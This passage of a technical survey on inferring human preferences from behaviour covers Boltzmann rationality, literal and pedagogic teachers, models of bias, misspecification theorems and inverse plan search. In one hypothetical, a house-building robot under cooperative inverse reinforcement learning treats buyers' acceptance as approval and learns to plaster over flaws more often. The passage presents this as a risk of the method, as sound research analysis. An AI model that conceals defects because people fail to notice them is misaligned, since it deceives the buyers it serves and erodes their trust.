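Here c is what the person did, and C is the set of options to which the model assigns probabilities. The function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function r can score a route but not a sentence or the press of a switch. To interpret a new kind of feedback, a researcher has to specify C and ψ.

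| What the person does | What they could have done | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Taken any other path | That path |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Given any other instruction | An average over the paths that fit it |
| Writes a reward function | Written a different one | The behaviour it produces in training |
| Switches the robot off | Done nothing | Stopping here, or carrying on |
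| Punishes the robot | Rewarded it | What the person had expected, or what the robot did |
| Keeps off a carpet | Left the room in another state | The past behaviour that leads to each state |

The off switch shows how much an inference from behaviour depends on the options the person had. Suppose a robot is about to move a vase and assigns equal probability to the move being worth 3 or −3 to its owner, while stopping is worth 0. With β = 1, an owner for whom the move is worth −3 switches the robot off 95% of the time, and one for whom it is worth 3 does so 5% of the time. If the owner switches it off, the odds are 20 to 1 that the move was a bad idea, and the robot can apply this to other vases. If the owner had watched and done nothing, the odds would be 20 to 1 the other way. But if the owner was in another room, they weren't choosing between these options, and the robot would be wrong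 to treat their inaction as approval. Jeon and colleagues recognise that a researcher who has to guess the set of options may guess wrong.

Applied to language, the formula is equivalent to RSA. A robot that stands still has obeyed the instruction "do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Even the kind of feedback a person chooses is informative. If an owner reaches for the off switch instead of gently correcting the robot, this suggests that the robot was about to do something serious.

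Not all the behaviour in the table is communication. The people who kept off the carpet weren't telling anyone anything, and the formula only requires their behaviour to be roughly sensible given what they want. The formula is in effect Boltzmann rationality with a more careful description of the person's options. That removes the apparent irrationality that comes from an observer's mistake about the options, but it doesn't help with someone who keeps choosing badly from options the observer has described correctly. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model of the person, a robot could end up with a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

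### Instructions and descriptions

People who can talk to a machine have to decide what to tell it. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compare two kinds of remark, using the example of an expert who takes a beginner out to pick mushrooms. An *instruction* says what to do, such as "pick the spotted red one". A *description* says something about the rewards, such as "blue ones are bad". They assume that a helpful speaker chooses whatever will earn the listener the most, and they write the value of a remark as

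U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

where H, the *horizon*, is the number of choices the listener will make before getting more help.

Suppose an instruction leads the beginner to a mushroom worth 2 in this patch, but raises the average value of later choices to only 0.3, because the same mushroom will rarely be there. A description is worth 1 here and 0.8 in each later patch. If the beginner will choose only once or twice, the expert should give the instruction. With three choices the two are equally good, and with ten the description yields 8.2 against 4.7. Sumers and colleagues found the same shift from instructions to descriptions in simulations. When the beginner had many choices to make, the speaker used only descriptions, and sometimes described a colour absent from the current patch, because that colour would matter most later.

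A pragmatic listener reverses this reasoning to infer the rewards. If the expert expects the beginner to go off alone and mentions only that blue mushrooms are bad, then blue is probably the feature that matters most. If the expert expects to stay, the remark may just be about the mushrooms in front of them. A listener who mistakes one situation for the other will infer the wrong rewards, so Sumers and colleagues have the listener infer the horizon and the rewards together. In an experiment with human speakers, their model predicted what people said, and the pragmatic listener recovered the rewards.

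Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combined language with action in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024). Their system assumes that a person's goal produces both their actions and their words, so each can clarify the other. For example, someone who carries two bowls to a table and says "bring the spoons" probably wants two spoons, though neither the bowls nor the words would settle this alone. The system calculates a probability for each goal, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. In tests, it inferred goals more accurately and helped more efficiently than simpler methods, and its answers were similar to people's. It cannot yet deal with large numbers of goals or plan its actions to find out what the person wants, though it could be extended to ask them.

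### People who do not teach as the model expects

Reading behaviour as communication depends on knowing whether the person is trying to communicate. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when a robot gets this wrong. They call a person *literal* if they just pursue their goal and *pedagogic* if they also try to teach. A literal robot assumes people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes they are pedagogic.

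In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and wants to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person walks on it half the time, while a pedagogic person always does, to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. The robot starts out thinking the two cases are equally likely, then sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes a literal person, lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third. A pedagogic robot, which assumes a pedagogic person, lowers it to zero, because that person would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If grass is allowed and a literal person happened to take the pavement, the pedagogic robot is wrongly certain that grass is forbidden.

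We can measure each robot's error by the square of the gap between its probability and the truth, averaged over both cases.

| Person | Robot | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order, with ties possible, in every game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. A pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic person with a literal robot. The second pair does at least as well as a literal person with a literal robot, because a pedagogic person has improved on literal behaviour with a literal robot in mind. A literal person with a pedagogic robot comes last, because a literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

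Which robot to build depends on what proportion of people teach. The theorem doesn't settle the choice because it compares two mistakes made with different people. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot has the lower average error if more than 60% of people teach.

Milli and Dragan then took the paths from the coloured-tile experiment of Ho and colleagues and had each robot guess which of eight possible reward functions the person had in mind. As they expected from the theorem, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who were only doing the task. Unexpectedly, the literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, and the data come from about 60 people playing one game, so the result is better evidence that the pedagogic assumption failed to help than that it did harm. Even a failure to help is a serious problem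 for the approach, because these people had been told to teach and psychologists had already tuned the pedagogic model to their behaviour.

Differences between people seem to be part of the explanation. The literal model better described 89.7% of those who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, as it would be in the grass example. Real teachers must therefore also depart from the model in other ways, which nobody has identified and which affect the literal robot less.

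A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' steps far better than either one alone, yet a robot that used the mixture inferred the rewards no more accurately. Milli and Dragan prove that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring its cause. Their proof is a small numerical example, retold here with walkers. Three people want the café, and two of them take West Street and one takes Middle Street. Six want donuts, and two of them take Middle Street and four take East Street. One model has these proportions exactly right. A second swaps the proportions for the donut eaters, putting two thirds of them on Middle Street. The observer assumes that the two goals are equally common. For the three people on Middle Street, the accurate model gives even odds, while the inaccurate one gives two-to-one odds on donuts, which is the right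 goal for two of the three. The inaccurate model does better because its error offsets the observer's mistaken prior. Shah and colleagues' network is a more extreme case, because it predicted behaviour well from rewards that were meaningless.

A robot might do better by judging how much each person is trying to communicate. Listeners may do something similar. In a doctoral dissertation, Mayn investigates why people differ in this kind of reasoning and how listeners adjust to a speaker's competence. Sumers and colleagues offer their joint inference of horizon and rewards as an answer to Milli and Dragan, and it worked with human speakers. This may be because words have agreed meanings, so a listener is less likely to be misled by wrong assumptions than when interpreting a path over coloured tiles. Milli and Dragan themselves suggest building robots that are easier to teach. A literal robot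 may be easier to teach because people can more easily see what it will conclude, and the standard algorithm in Ho and colleagues' experiment did learn more from teachers.

Cooperative IRL in its original form carries a further risk, because the robot assumes that people play the best possible strategy. Suppose someone would love to solve a puzzle but can't do it without a hint, and gives up. The robot assumes that anyone who wanted to solve the puzzle would have solved it, so it concludes that this person doesn't care and withholds the hint. Or suppose a robot that builds houses can either leave flaws visible or plaster over them. Buyers accept the plastered houses because they can't see the flaws. If the robot treats every acceptance as an expert move, it will conclude that buyers don't mind concealment, and will conceal more. It can reach this conclusion even if it correctly predicts that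 buyers will miss the flaws, because it doesn't use that prediction when it updates its beliefs about what they want. Adding softmax noise, as Fisac and colleagues do, allows for occasional slips but not for a mistake that buyers make every time.

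## When human irrationality helps or misleads inference

All four positions on human mistakes depend on a model of the person, and no such model will be exactly right. How much this matters depends on how much an error about the person's planning distorts the values inferred from their behaviour. Experiments with simulated people suggest that a rough model of a bias is often good enough, but some theorems show that a tiny error can make the inferred values badly wrong.

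A better model of irrationality can prevent a wrong inference about what someone values, as it did for Alice, the procrastinator who left a tedious job until the last of her nine days. Her waiting wrongly suggested indifference under a model that allowed only for random error. When Steinhardt and Evans ran the same calculation with a model in which she might also be a hyperbolic discounter, the probability that she didn't care about the job never became high.

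A simplified version shows why. Suppose the work has a utility of −1 for Alice on the day she does it, a reward of 2.5 arrives the day after, and she is a naive discounter with k = 1. Doing the job today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and doing it tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. She therefore waits, and makes the same comparison the next morning. On day nine she can no longer put it off, and she works because 0.25 is better than nothing. Any reward between 2 and 3 produces the same behaviour, so we should expect eight days of waiting from someone who values the reward two to three times as much as she dislikes the work.

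### Ninety-nine dull days

Steinhardt and Evans also imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but other small errors in the model might bring its accuracy below 99%.

Suppose the enjoyment model gives dull work a probability of 99% every day, including the last, when the person does something else. It assigns the whole 100-day record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. If the goal model slightly underestimates the person's persistence and gives each day's actual behaviour a probability of 94%, it assigns the record 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0021, so Bayes' rule favours the enjoyment model by 1.8 to 1. At 95% a day, it would favour the goal model by 1.6 to 1, so a one-point difference in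 how accurately the goal model predicts persistence changes which account of the person's values is favoured.

Real behaviour contains more detail than this, which should help the correct model. Someone studying for an exam, for example, will concentrate on what it covers, while someone reading for pleasure has no reason to. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but cite the history of language modelling as a warning. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated text as little more than a sequence of words predicted the next word better than tree-based models did. They suggest paying special attention to the predictions most closely tied to the reward. In the example, that would mean giving extra weight to day 100, which requires already knowing that day 100 is important.

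The records that companies hold could make this harder. A student's online history may show months of course reading but not the exam or the internship that followed. Observers can also be wrong about what a person was able to do. An observer who doesn't realise that a walker can't afford the bus may infer that the walker likes walking. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Freedman, Shah and Dragan found that this kind of error can be catastrophic.

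### Eight ways to plan badly

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared eight biases on the same tasks. They started from the Bellman equation, which is the earlier formula for a perfect planner's Q(s,a) rewritten for the value V of a state:

V(s) = max Σ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Each bias changes one part of the equation.

| Part of the equation | What the biased planner does | Bias |
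|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Averages over actions, giving better ones more weight, and chooses by the softmax rule | Random error |
| Probabilities P | Raises each to the power n and rescales them | Illusion of control, if n is above 1 |
| Probabilities P | Multiplies each by exp(ω × value of the outcome) and rescales them | Optimism, or pessimism if ω is negative |
| Reward R | Compresses large gains and losses, and multiplies losses by a constant | Prospect bias |
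| Reward plus future value | Looks for the best single moment instead of the best total | Neglect of duration |
| Discount factor γ | Uses a lower one | Myopia |
| Discount factor γ | Ignores everything more than h steps away | Myopia |
| Discount factor γ | Uses a form of hyperbolic discounting | Time inconsistency |

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. Three states each had a reward that could take four values, giving 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person took 3, 15 or 30 steps, and an observer who knew the person's bias and its strength inferred the rewards by applying Bayes' rule exactly. Any failure therefore came from the behaviour rather than from approximations in the calculation.

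The observer's score is its *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it ends up giving to the true reward function. Lower scores are better. An observer that has learned nothing gives each candidate a probability of 1/64 and scores 4.16.

When people took 30 steps, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than from a perfectly rational person. Chan and colleagues compared each bias at its best strength. Optimism (ω = 3.16) helped most. The opposite of an illusion of control (n = 0.1), which makes people treat a 90% chance as if it were about 55%, came second, and random error (β = 10) came third. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The experiment shows that biases can help an observer, but it leaves open whether the biases people actually have do so.

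### Why mistakes can be informative

Someone who always makes the better choice reveals which option they prefer, but not by how much. Suppose the café and the donut store stand side by side, and the café is worth either 1 or 3 more to the walker. A perfect chooser goes to the café every evening in both cases. A walker who follows the softmax rule with β = 1 goes there 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. Seven café visits in ten evenings are about 29 times as likely if the gap is 1 as if it is 3. The size of the gap matters if the café moves two blocks further away, because the extra walk is worthwhile only if the gap is 3.

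Chan and colleagues prove a general version of this. In some simple choices, perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the size of a reward, while the exact choice probabilities of a softmax chooser determine it completely, provided the observer knows β. Since β multiplies the gap, an observer who has to estimate both from these choices learns nothing more about the reward's size from the noise.

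Bias can also help inference when there is no randomness. In another simulation, a driver merges between two cars, and an observer tries to work out how much the driver cares about speed, with four possible answers. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared about speed enough. The observer's log loss started at 1.39 and was 1.38 after watching the seven-step driver, 0.82 after the five-step driver and 0.69 after the three-step driver.

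Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This would be a form of teaching, and the robot would have to know that the person was acting short-sightedly. If it mistook a short-sighted driver's overtaking for competent driving, it might wrongly infer that the driver doesn't mind leaving the road.

### Worse than not looking

Chan and colleagues also gave the biased behaviour to an observer who assumed that everyone follows the softmax rule with β = 10. This observer could do worse than the prior, so ignoring the behaviour would have been better. In one case, a person who looked only four steps ahead went to a nearby reward because a better one was more than four steps away. The observer concluded that the nearby reward couldn't be much smaller than the distant one.

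The donut eater example shows that watching someone's choices can make an observer's beliefs about their preferences less accurate. Before seeing any dinners, the observer assigns a probability of one half to the truth, that the eater prefers the café, which gives a log loss of 0.69. After ten evenings with seven donut dinners, an observer who assumes β = 2 puts the odds against the truth at e⁸ to 1, and the log loss rises to 8. The log loss is 40 with β = 10 and 2.1 with β = 0.5. The choice of β = 10 therefore probably made the noise-only model look worse than a lower β would have, although even at β = 0.5 the observer does worse than the prior.

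An observer with a roughly correct model of the bias did much better. In many of the tests, knowing the kind of bias was enough, even if the observer was wrong about its strength. Confusing the two kinds of myopia in the table also did less harm than assuming random error. This supports Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's plan of writing known biases into the planner, because psychologists are more likely to identify a bias than to measure it exactly in each person. However, each simulated person had only one bias, while real people combine several.

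### Choices under uncertainty

A perfectly rational person can also reveal how strongly they prefer something if their situation varies. If they walk two extra blocks to the café but not three, the café must be worth between two and three blocks of walking more to them than the donut store. The perfectly rational person in the earlier example was uninformative only because the two options were never close to equally good.

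*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that uncertainty can produce this kind of variation. In one example, an emergency doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat someone who is incurs a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c for treating the patient and q(1 − c) for sending them home. Treatment is better whenever q is greater than c.

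The doctor's threshold for treatment therefore equals c. If a doctor treats patients whose risk is 15% and sends home those whose risk is 8%, then c lies between 0.08 and 0.15, so this doctor considers a missed heart attack roughly 6 to 12 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. With a perfect test, every doctor would treat only the patients who tested positive, and no amount of data would reveal c. Similarly, nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test, but people who weigh freedom and public health differently may disagree about a traveller with a few symptoms.

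To find c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the observer needs ten times as many.

The method can handle some consistent mistakes, such as those of a hurried doctor who might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. The threshold then applies to the risk given those two measurements, and the same formula holds if the observer knows what the doctor ignores. If the observer must also infer what the doctor ignores, Laidlaw and Russell need a further technical condition, and the number of decisions their guarantee requires grows with 1/ε². If the observer assumes only that the doctor's decisions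 are close to the best possible, the observer can't determine c even with unlimited data.

The observer also has to know what risks the doctor perceives. Suppose a doctor wants to treat anyone with a risk above 20% but thinks every risk is twice as high as it is. The doctor will therefore treat anyone whose true risk is above 10%. An observer who assumes that the doctor judges risks correctly will conclude that the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the doctor considers it only four times as bad.

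### Which errors a model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before an observer with unlimited data draws the wrong conclusion. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will still find the best policy if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes each of the others at least occasionally. The errors don't have to follow the softmax rule. A walker who prefers the café and eats there on 88 evenings out of 100 meets this condition, but the donut eater, who has the same preference and eats there on only three evenings out of ten, does not.

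Identifying the best policy isn't always enough, because it may not be available. Suppose someone values the café at 3, the noodle shop at 2 and a donut at 0, but chooses them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. An observer who ranks them by frequency correctly puts the café first but puts donuts ahead of noodles, so a machine that relied on this ranking would choose wrongly whenever the café was closed. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality is sure to rank all policies correctly only if the sole error is in β. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no such guarantee if there is any error in that assumption.

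In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that when actions can vary continuously, an observer's model of the human can be almost exactly right in every situation and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

Their example resembles a person setting a dial between 0 and 1. The person wants a low setting but is also strongly attracted to a range around 1, which is so narrow that the attraction hardly changes their overall behaviour. If the observer sees only one setting and it falls in that range, the observer will conclude that the person wants a high setting. Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the data.

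They also prove a more encouraging result. Let D be the model's error, measured as the average amount by which its log probabilities for the person's actions fall short of the true ones. If θ* is the true reward parameter and θ̃ the inferred one, then under certain conditions

average of (θ̃ − θ*)² ≤ 2D/κ

The main condition is that the log probability of each action, as a function of the reward, curves downwards by at least κ everywhere. Any reward at a distance d from the best-fitting one then fits the behaviour at least κd²/2 worse. With plenty of data, the true reward fits at most D worse than the best-fitting reward, so the squared distance between the two is at most 2D/κ.

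This condition can fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is best if the reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Even when the condition holds, the bound may be too loose to help. Suppose the observer of the donut eater assumes β = 2 and believes that the café is worth between 1 less and 1 more than a donut. Then D is about 0.92 and κ about 0.42, so the theorem allows a squared error of up to 4.4, which is more than the largest possible squared error of 4.

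### A discount factor that is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring errors by the distance between two reward functions. A slight preference for the café is close to a slight preference for donuts, but the two lead to opposite decisions. Reward functions that prefer the café by 1 and by 100 are far apart, even though both lead to the café when the two places are next door to each other.

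They measure the distance between two reward functions by comparing how the functions rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They prove that an observer who is even slightly wrong about the person's discount factor may infer a reward function about 0.5 from the true one, roughly as far as an unrelated function would be.

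Suppose the person multiplies future rewards by 0.96 per step and the observer assumes 0.95. On a two-step route to dinner, the observer could add 950 to the reward for the first step and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the second without changing any prediction, because 0.95 × 1,000 = 950. Under the person's real discount factor, these changes add up to 950 − 960 = −10, which is enough to turn the best route into the worst if dinner is worth only a few units.

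A mistake about how the world works can have the same effect. Suppose a step to the right on slippery ground goes straight ahead or along either diagonal, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each movement, and another gives −1 for moving straight and 2 for each diagonal. A step to the right on slippery ground averages 1 under both, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching someone there. On firm ground, where every step goes straight, the first function rewards moving right and the second penalises it.

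The later theorem shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct results, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would produce them. But the theorem describes the worst case, and the dinner example needs hidden rewards hundreds of times larger than the value of the dinner. An observer whose prior favours small or simple rewards would rarely infer them. Skalse and Abate accept that narrowing the set of possible reward functions might avoid the problem, provided the true one stays in the set.

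Hong and colleagues, by contrast, prove that an error in the discount factor has at most a proportional effect on a person's behaviour and so, under their conditions, a limited effect on the inferred reward. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the behaviour best, which excludes rewards that cancel out. The observer in Chan and colleagues' experiment had a similar advantage, because it only had to choose among 64 reward functions. It could therefore learn from hyperbolic discounters, even though Skalse and Abate proved that such people's behaviour generally can't identify the best policy. An observer that already knows more about what people might want can therefore use a less accurate model of planning.

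### Tests on people

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulated people. Chan and colleagues didn't recruit real people because an experimenter can't give someone a particular bias, and people already have a mixture of biases, some of them undiscovered. Results from real people would also be hard to check, because any way of finding out what people really want, including asking them, depends on assumptions about how biases affect their answers.

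Hong and colleagues used data from ten people who played a game in which they landed a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate all ten players together and treated it as the true person. The observer's model started as a nearly perfect player, and as they gradually mixed in more of the network, the estimates of the pad's position improved without any sudden failures. Simulated players with a false idea of the spacecraft's acceleration, or with too little practice, gave similar results.

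This was a fairly easy test, because the observer had to infer only one number and every change brought the model closer to the truth. A psychologist who corrects one error in a model may leave another that the first had been offsetting. When Milli and Dragan studied real people's paths across coloured tiles, they found that a model that predicted teachers much better was no better at inferring the rewards. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a better model lowers the limit on the error without necessarily lowering the error itself.

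A more decisive experiment would give each participant a private list of payments for different outcomes and have them play games that tend to bring out a particular bias, such as planning too few steps ahead. Three observers would then infer the payments from the same behaviour. One would allow only for random error and estimate β, another would use a model of the bias fitted to other people, and the third would ignore the behaviour and keep to its prior. A competent planner would use each observer's conclusions to play new games for the participant, and the observer's score would be the money the participant earned. If the bias model did best and the noise-only model sometimes did worse than the prior, Chan and colleagues' main warning would hold for people as well as programs. The games should include choices between options of nearly equal value, so that unbiased players can also show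 how strongly they prefer one outcome to another.

Such an experiment could not show whether Fred, the smoker, is making a mistake by lighting a cigarette, because nobody has given him a list of payments. Researchers could let a machine act on each model's inferences about him, for instance by hiding his cigarettes or buying more, and ask him a month later which of the machine's decisions he was glad of. That test would rest on the normative assumption that his later judgement is the right standard.

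## The cost of planning inside inference

Chan and colleagues could apply Bayes' rule exactly because their simulated worlds were tiny and the observer had few hypotheses. Larger worlds soon require much more computation. To score a hypothesis about someone, the observer has to work out what a person like that would do, which means solving that person's planning problem. The total computation is the number of hypotheses times the computation needed to solve one planning problem, and models of bias increase both.

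Suppose an observer wants to infer five things about the walker on the restaurant map: how much they value the café and the noodles compared with a donut, how likely they think it is that the noodle shop is open, their discount constant k, and β. Ten possible values for each give 100,000 combinations. The walker may also be naive, sophisticated or free of discounting, so there are 300,000 planning problems to solve for a single walk. A programmer could skip 90,000 of them, because k makes no difference to a walker who doesn't discount. At one second each, the full set takes three and a half days. A sixth unknown with ten values would increase that to five weeks.

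Each problem is also larger than it would be for an unbiased, well-informed walker. On a map with 50 corners, that walker's planner needs one value per corner. If the noodle shop may be closed, the value of a corner also depends on whether the walker has seen the shop open, seen it closed or not yet looked, so the planner needs 150 values. If all four restaurants may be closed, there are 81 states of knowledge, so it needs 4,050. These counts assume that one look shows for certain whether a restaurant is open. If the evidence is unreliable, each glimpse shifts the walker's probabilities a little, and the planner has to compute values over a continuous range of beliefs.

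Hyperbolic discounting enlarges the problem again. For an exponential discounter, each extra step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so one value per corner is enough, no matter how far ahead the walker expects to reach it. A hyperbolic discounter compares the café with the donut differently from ten steps away than from two, so the program needs a separate value for each delay. With plans of up to 20 steps, it needs 81,000 values instead of 4,050.

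### Doing the same calculation more cheaply

Evans and colleagues enumerated every combination on their grid and used *dynamic programming*, which stores the answer to each smaller problem so that the computer solves it only once. Someone who chooses among four directions 20 times has about a trillion possible routes, but many of them reach the same corner after the same number of steps, and the best way to continue from there is the same for all of them. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2012) automates this reuse of answers for programs that contain other reasoners, as the observer's program contains the walker. The method is exact, but it works only on discrete problems whose parts recur, and it doesn't reduce the number of hypotheses.

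Faster hardware helps too. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, present memo, a language that turns such models into operations on large arrays of numbers, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. According to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*, older models sometimes took days to return results, and some now run at least 3,000 times faster, which would cut three and a half days to under two minutes. Adding four unknowns with ten values each would cancel that gain, because it multiplies the number of combinations by 10,000.

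The observer can instead sample, trying only a few thousand combinations and concentrating on the regions that fit the behaviour well. It must still compute a plan for each one, and it can miss an explanation that fits only within a narrow range, as temptation does for the naive walker's path.

Some methods avoid solving a new planning problem for every candidate reward. Adversarial IRL, which Kim and colleagues used, improves one policy and one reward function together in small steps. It produces a single reward function, so the observer doesn't learn whether a very different one would have fitted equally well. Shah and colleagues' network planner also takes little compute to run repeatedly, but it lost about 11 percentage points when the observer's assumptions were otherwise right.

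*Amortised inference* does most of the computation in advance. Dubey and colleagues simulated players with different limits on foresight and memory, calculated the exact probabilities for each record of play, and trained a network to reproduce them. The network gives its answer in one pass, whereas the computation needed for exact planning in their task grows exponentially with the number of steps a player looks ahead. But the network is less accurate. In diagrams with six levels, it identified how far ahead a player planned 45% of the time, compared with 72% for exact inference and 33% for guessing. It still ranked the tasks correctly by usefulness, which was its main purpose. Such a network can recognise only the kinds of planner included in its training, so researchers still have to specify the biases.

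### Planning no further than the person does

All of these methods treat the computation needed to model a person's planning as fixed. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) realised that it can be reduced because people seldom work out a complete plan before they start. They think a few steps ahead, act, and then think again, so an observer who assumes this has much less planning to do. Vikash Mansinghka, one of the team, says in MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* that to infer someone's goals, "you don't need to think further ahead than they do".

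The agent in their model behaves as follows:

1. While its current plan covers the situation it is in, it follows the plan without further thought.
2. When the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, it draws a random search budget, which is the number of possible situations it will examine. The average in the main tests was 38.
3. It examines situations one at a time, choosing the next one, s, with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/λ). Here f(s) is the cost of reaching s plus a rough estimate of the distance from s to the goal, and λ sets how random the search is.
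4. When the budget is used up, it adopts the plan that leads to the last situation it examined, and starts to act.

With λ = 0.1, the value in the main tests, the agent is about 22,000 times less likely to pick a situation than one that looks a step better. Its mistakes therefore come mostly from stopping too early or from a misleading estimate of distance. For example, an estimate that ignores locked doors can lead the agent towards something it can't reach.

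The observer's algorithm, *sequential inverse plan search*, keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan for reaching it. The main tests used ten guesses per goal. After each step the agent takes, the algorithm advances every guess by one step and reduces the weight of those that predicted something else. It plans again only for guesses whose plans have run out. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it copies high-weight guesses and drops low-weight ones. An optional procedure can revive a discarded goal that the agent now seems to be approaching, or redo a plan from the point where it went wrong. The team needed this procedure to handle plans that failed badly, but left it out of the speed tests because it is slow and hard to tune.

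They compared the algorithm with Bayesian IRL, which calculated a softmax policy for every goal before the agent moved. In one version, the IRL program sampled situations at random while planning. In the other, the researchers supplied it in advance with the situations the agents would visit, which no real observer would have. The four tasks were driving a taxi passenger to a destination, fetching one of three gems from a maze with locked doors, stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and attacking computer servers in one of 20 ways. The table gives how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path, and its average computing time per step.

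| Task | Possible situations | Inverse plan search | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 125 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Gems | about 10⁵ | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Block words | about 10⁵ | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Server attacks | about 10³⁰ | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

In the three larger tasks, inverse plan search was between 15 and 180 times faster than ordinary Bayesian IRL. The exact ratios don't mean much, because the two programs were written in different languages and ran on different computers, and the researchers decided when to stop the IRL program's planning. The accuracy figures are more informative. In the gem and server tasks, Bayesian IRL did no better than chance because it never finished planning. In the tiny taxi world, where it could finish, it was faster and more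 accurate than inverse plan search.

In the last column, once the researchers had removed most of the planning computation, plain softmax noise identified the goal more often than inverse plan search in every task, even though the data included paths from agents that planned in the short-sighted way inverse plan search assumes. Most of the advantage in the table therefore comes from needing less computation rather than from the new model of mistakes. However, inverse plan search was more confident when it was right. In the gem task, it gave the true goal an average probability of 61% at this stage, compared with 42% for softmax noise.

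The model of mistakes matters more when a plan fails badly. In one maze, the agent needs several keys to reach the blue gem but spends its only key on the first door and gets stuck. Inverse plan search infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, since an agent that plans only a short way ahead might well do this. Bayesian IRL continues to favour the red gem, because an agent that had planned the whole route would be very unlikely to open that door in pursuit of the blue one. Once no gem is within reach, the rest of the agent's behaviour provides no evidence either way.

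When the agent turns back to fetch a forgotten key, the softmax model treats each step back as a fairly likely slip, so it is slow to change its conclusion. Human observers changed their minds more sharply. Eight people watched ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with inverse plan search and at 0.51 with Bayesian IRL, even though Bayesian IRL had advance knowledge.

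Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried the algorithm on 30 paths from each of five human players, and it picked the right gem 79% of the time and the right word 73% of the time. The players' true goals were known, but the algorithm only had to choose from a list of three or five. The saving in computation also depends on the kind of bias. A person who thinks less takes less computation to simulate, but simulating one who discounts hyperbolically still requires a value for every delay that their plan covers.

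### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

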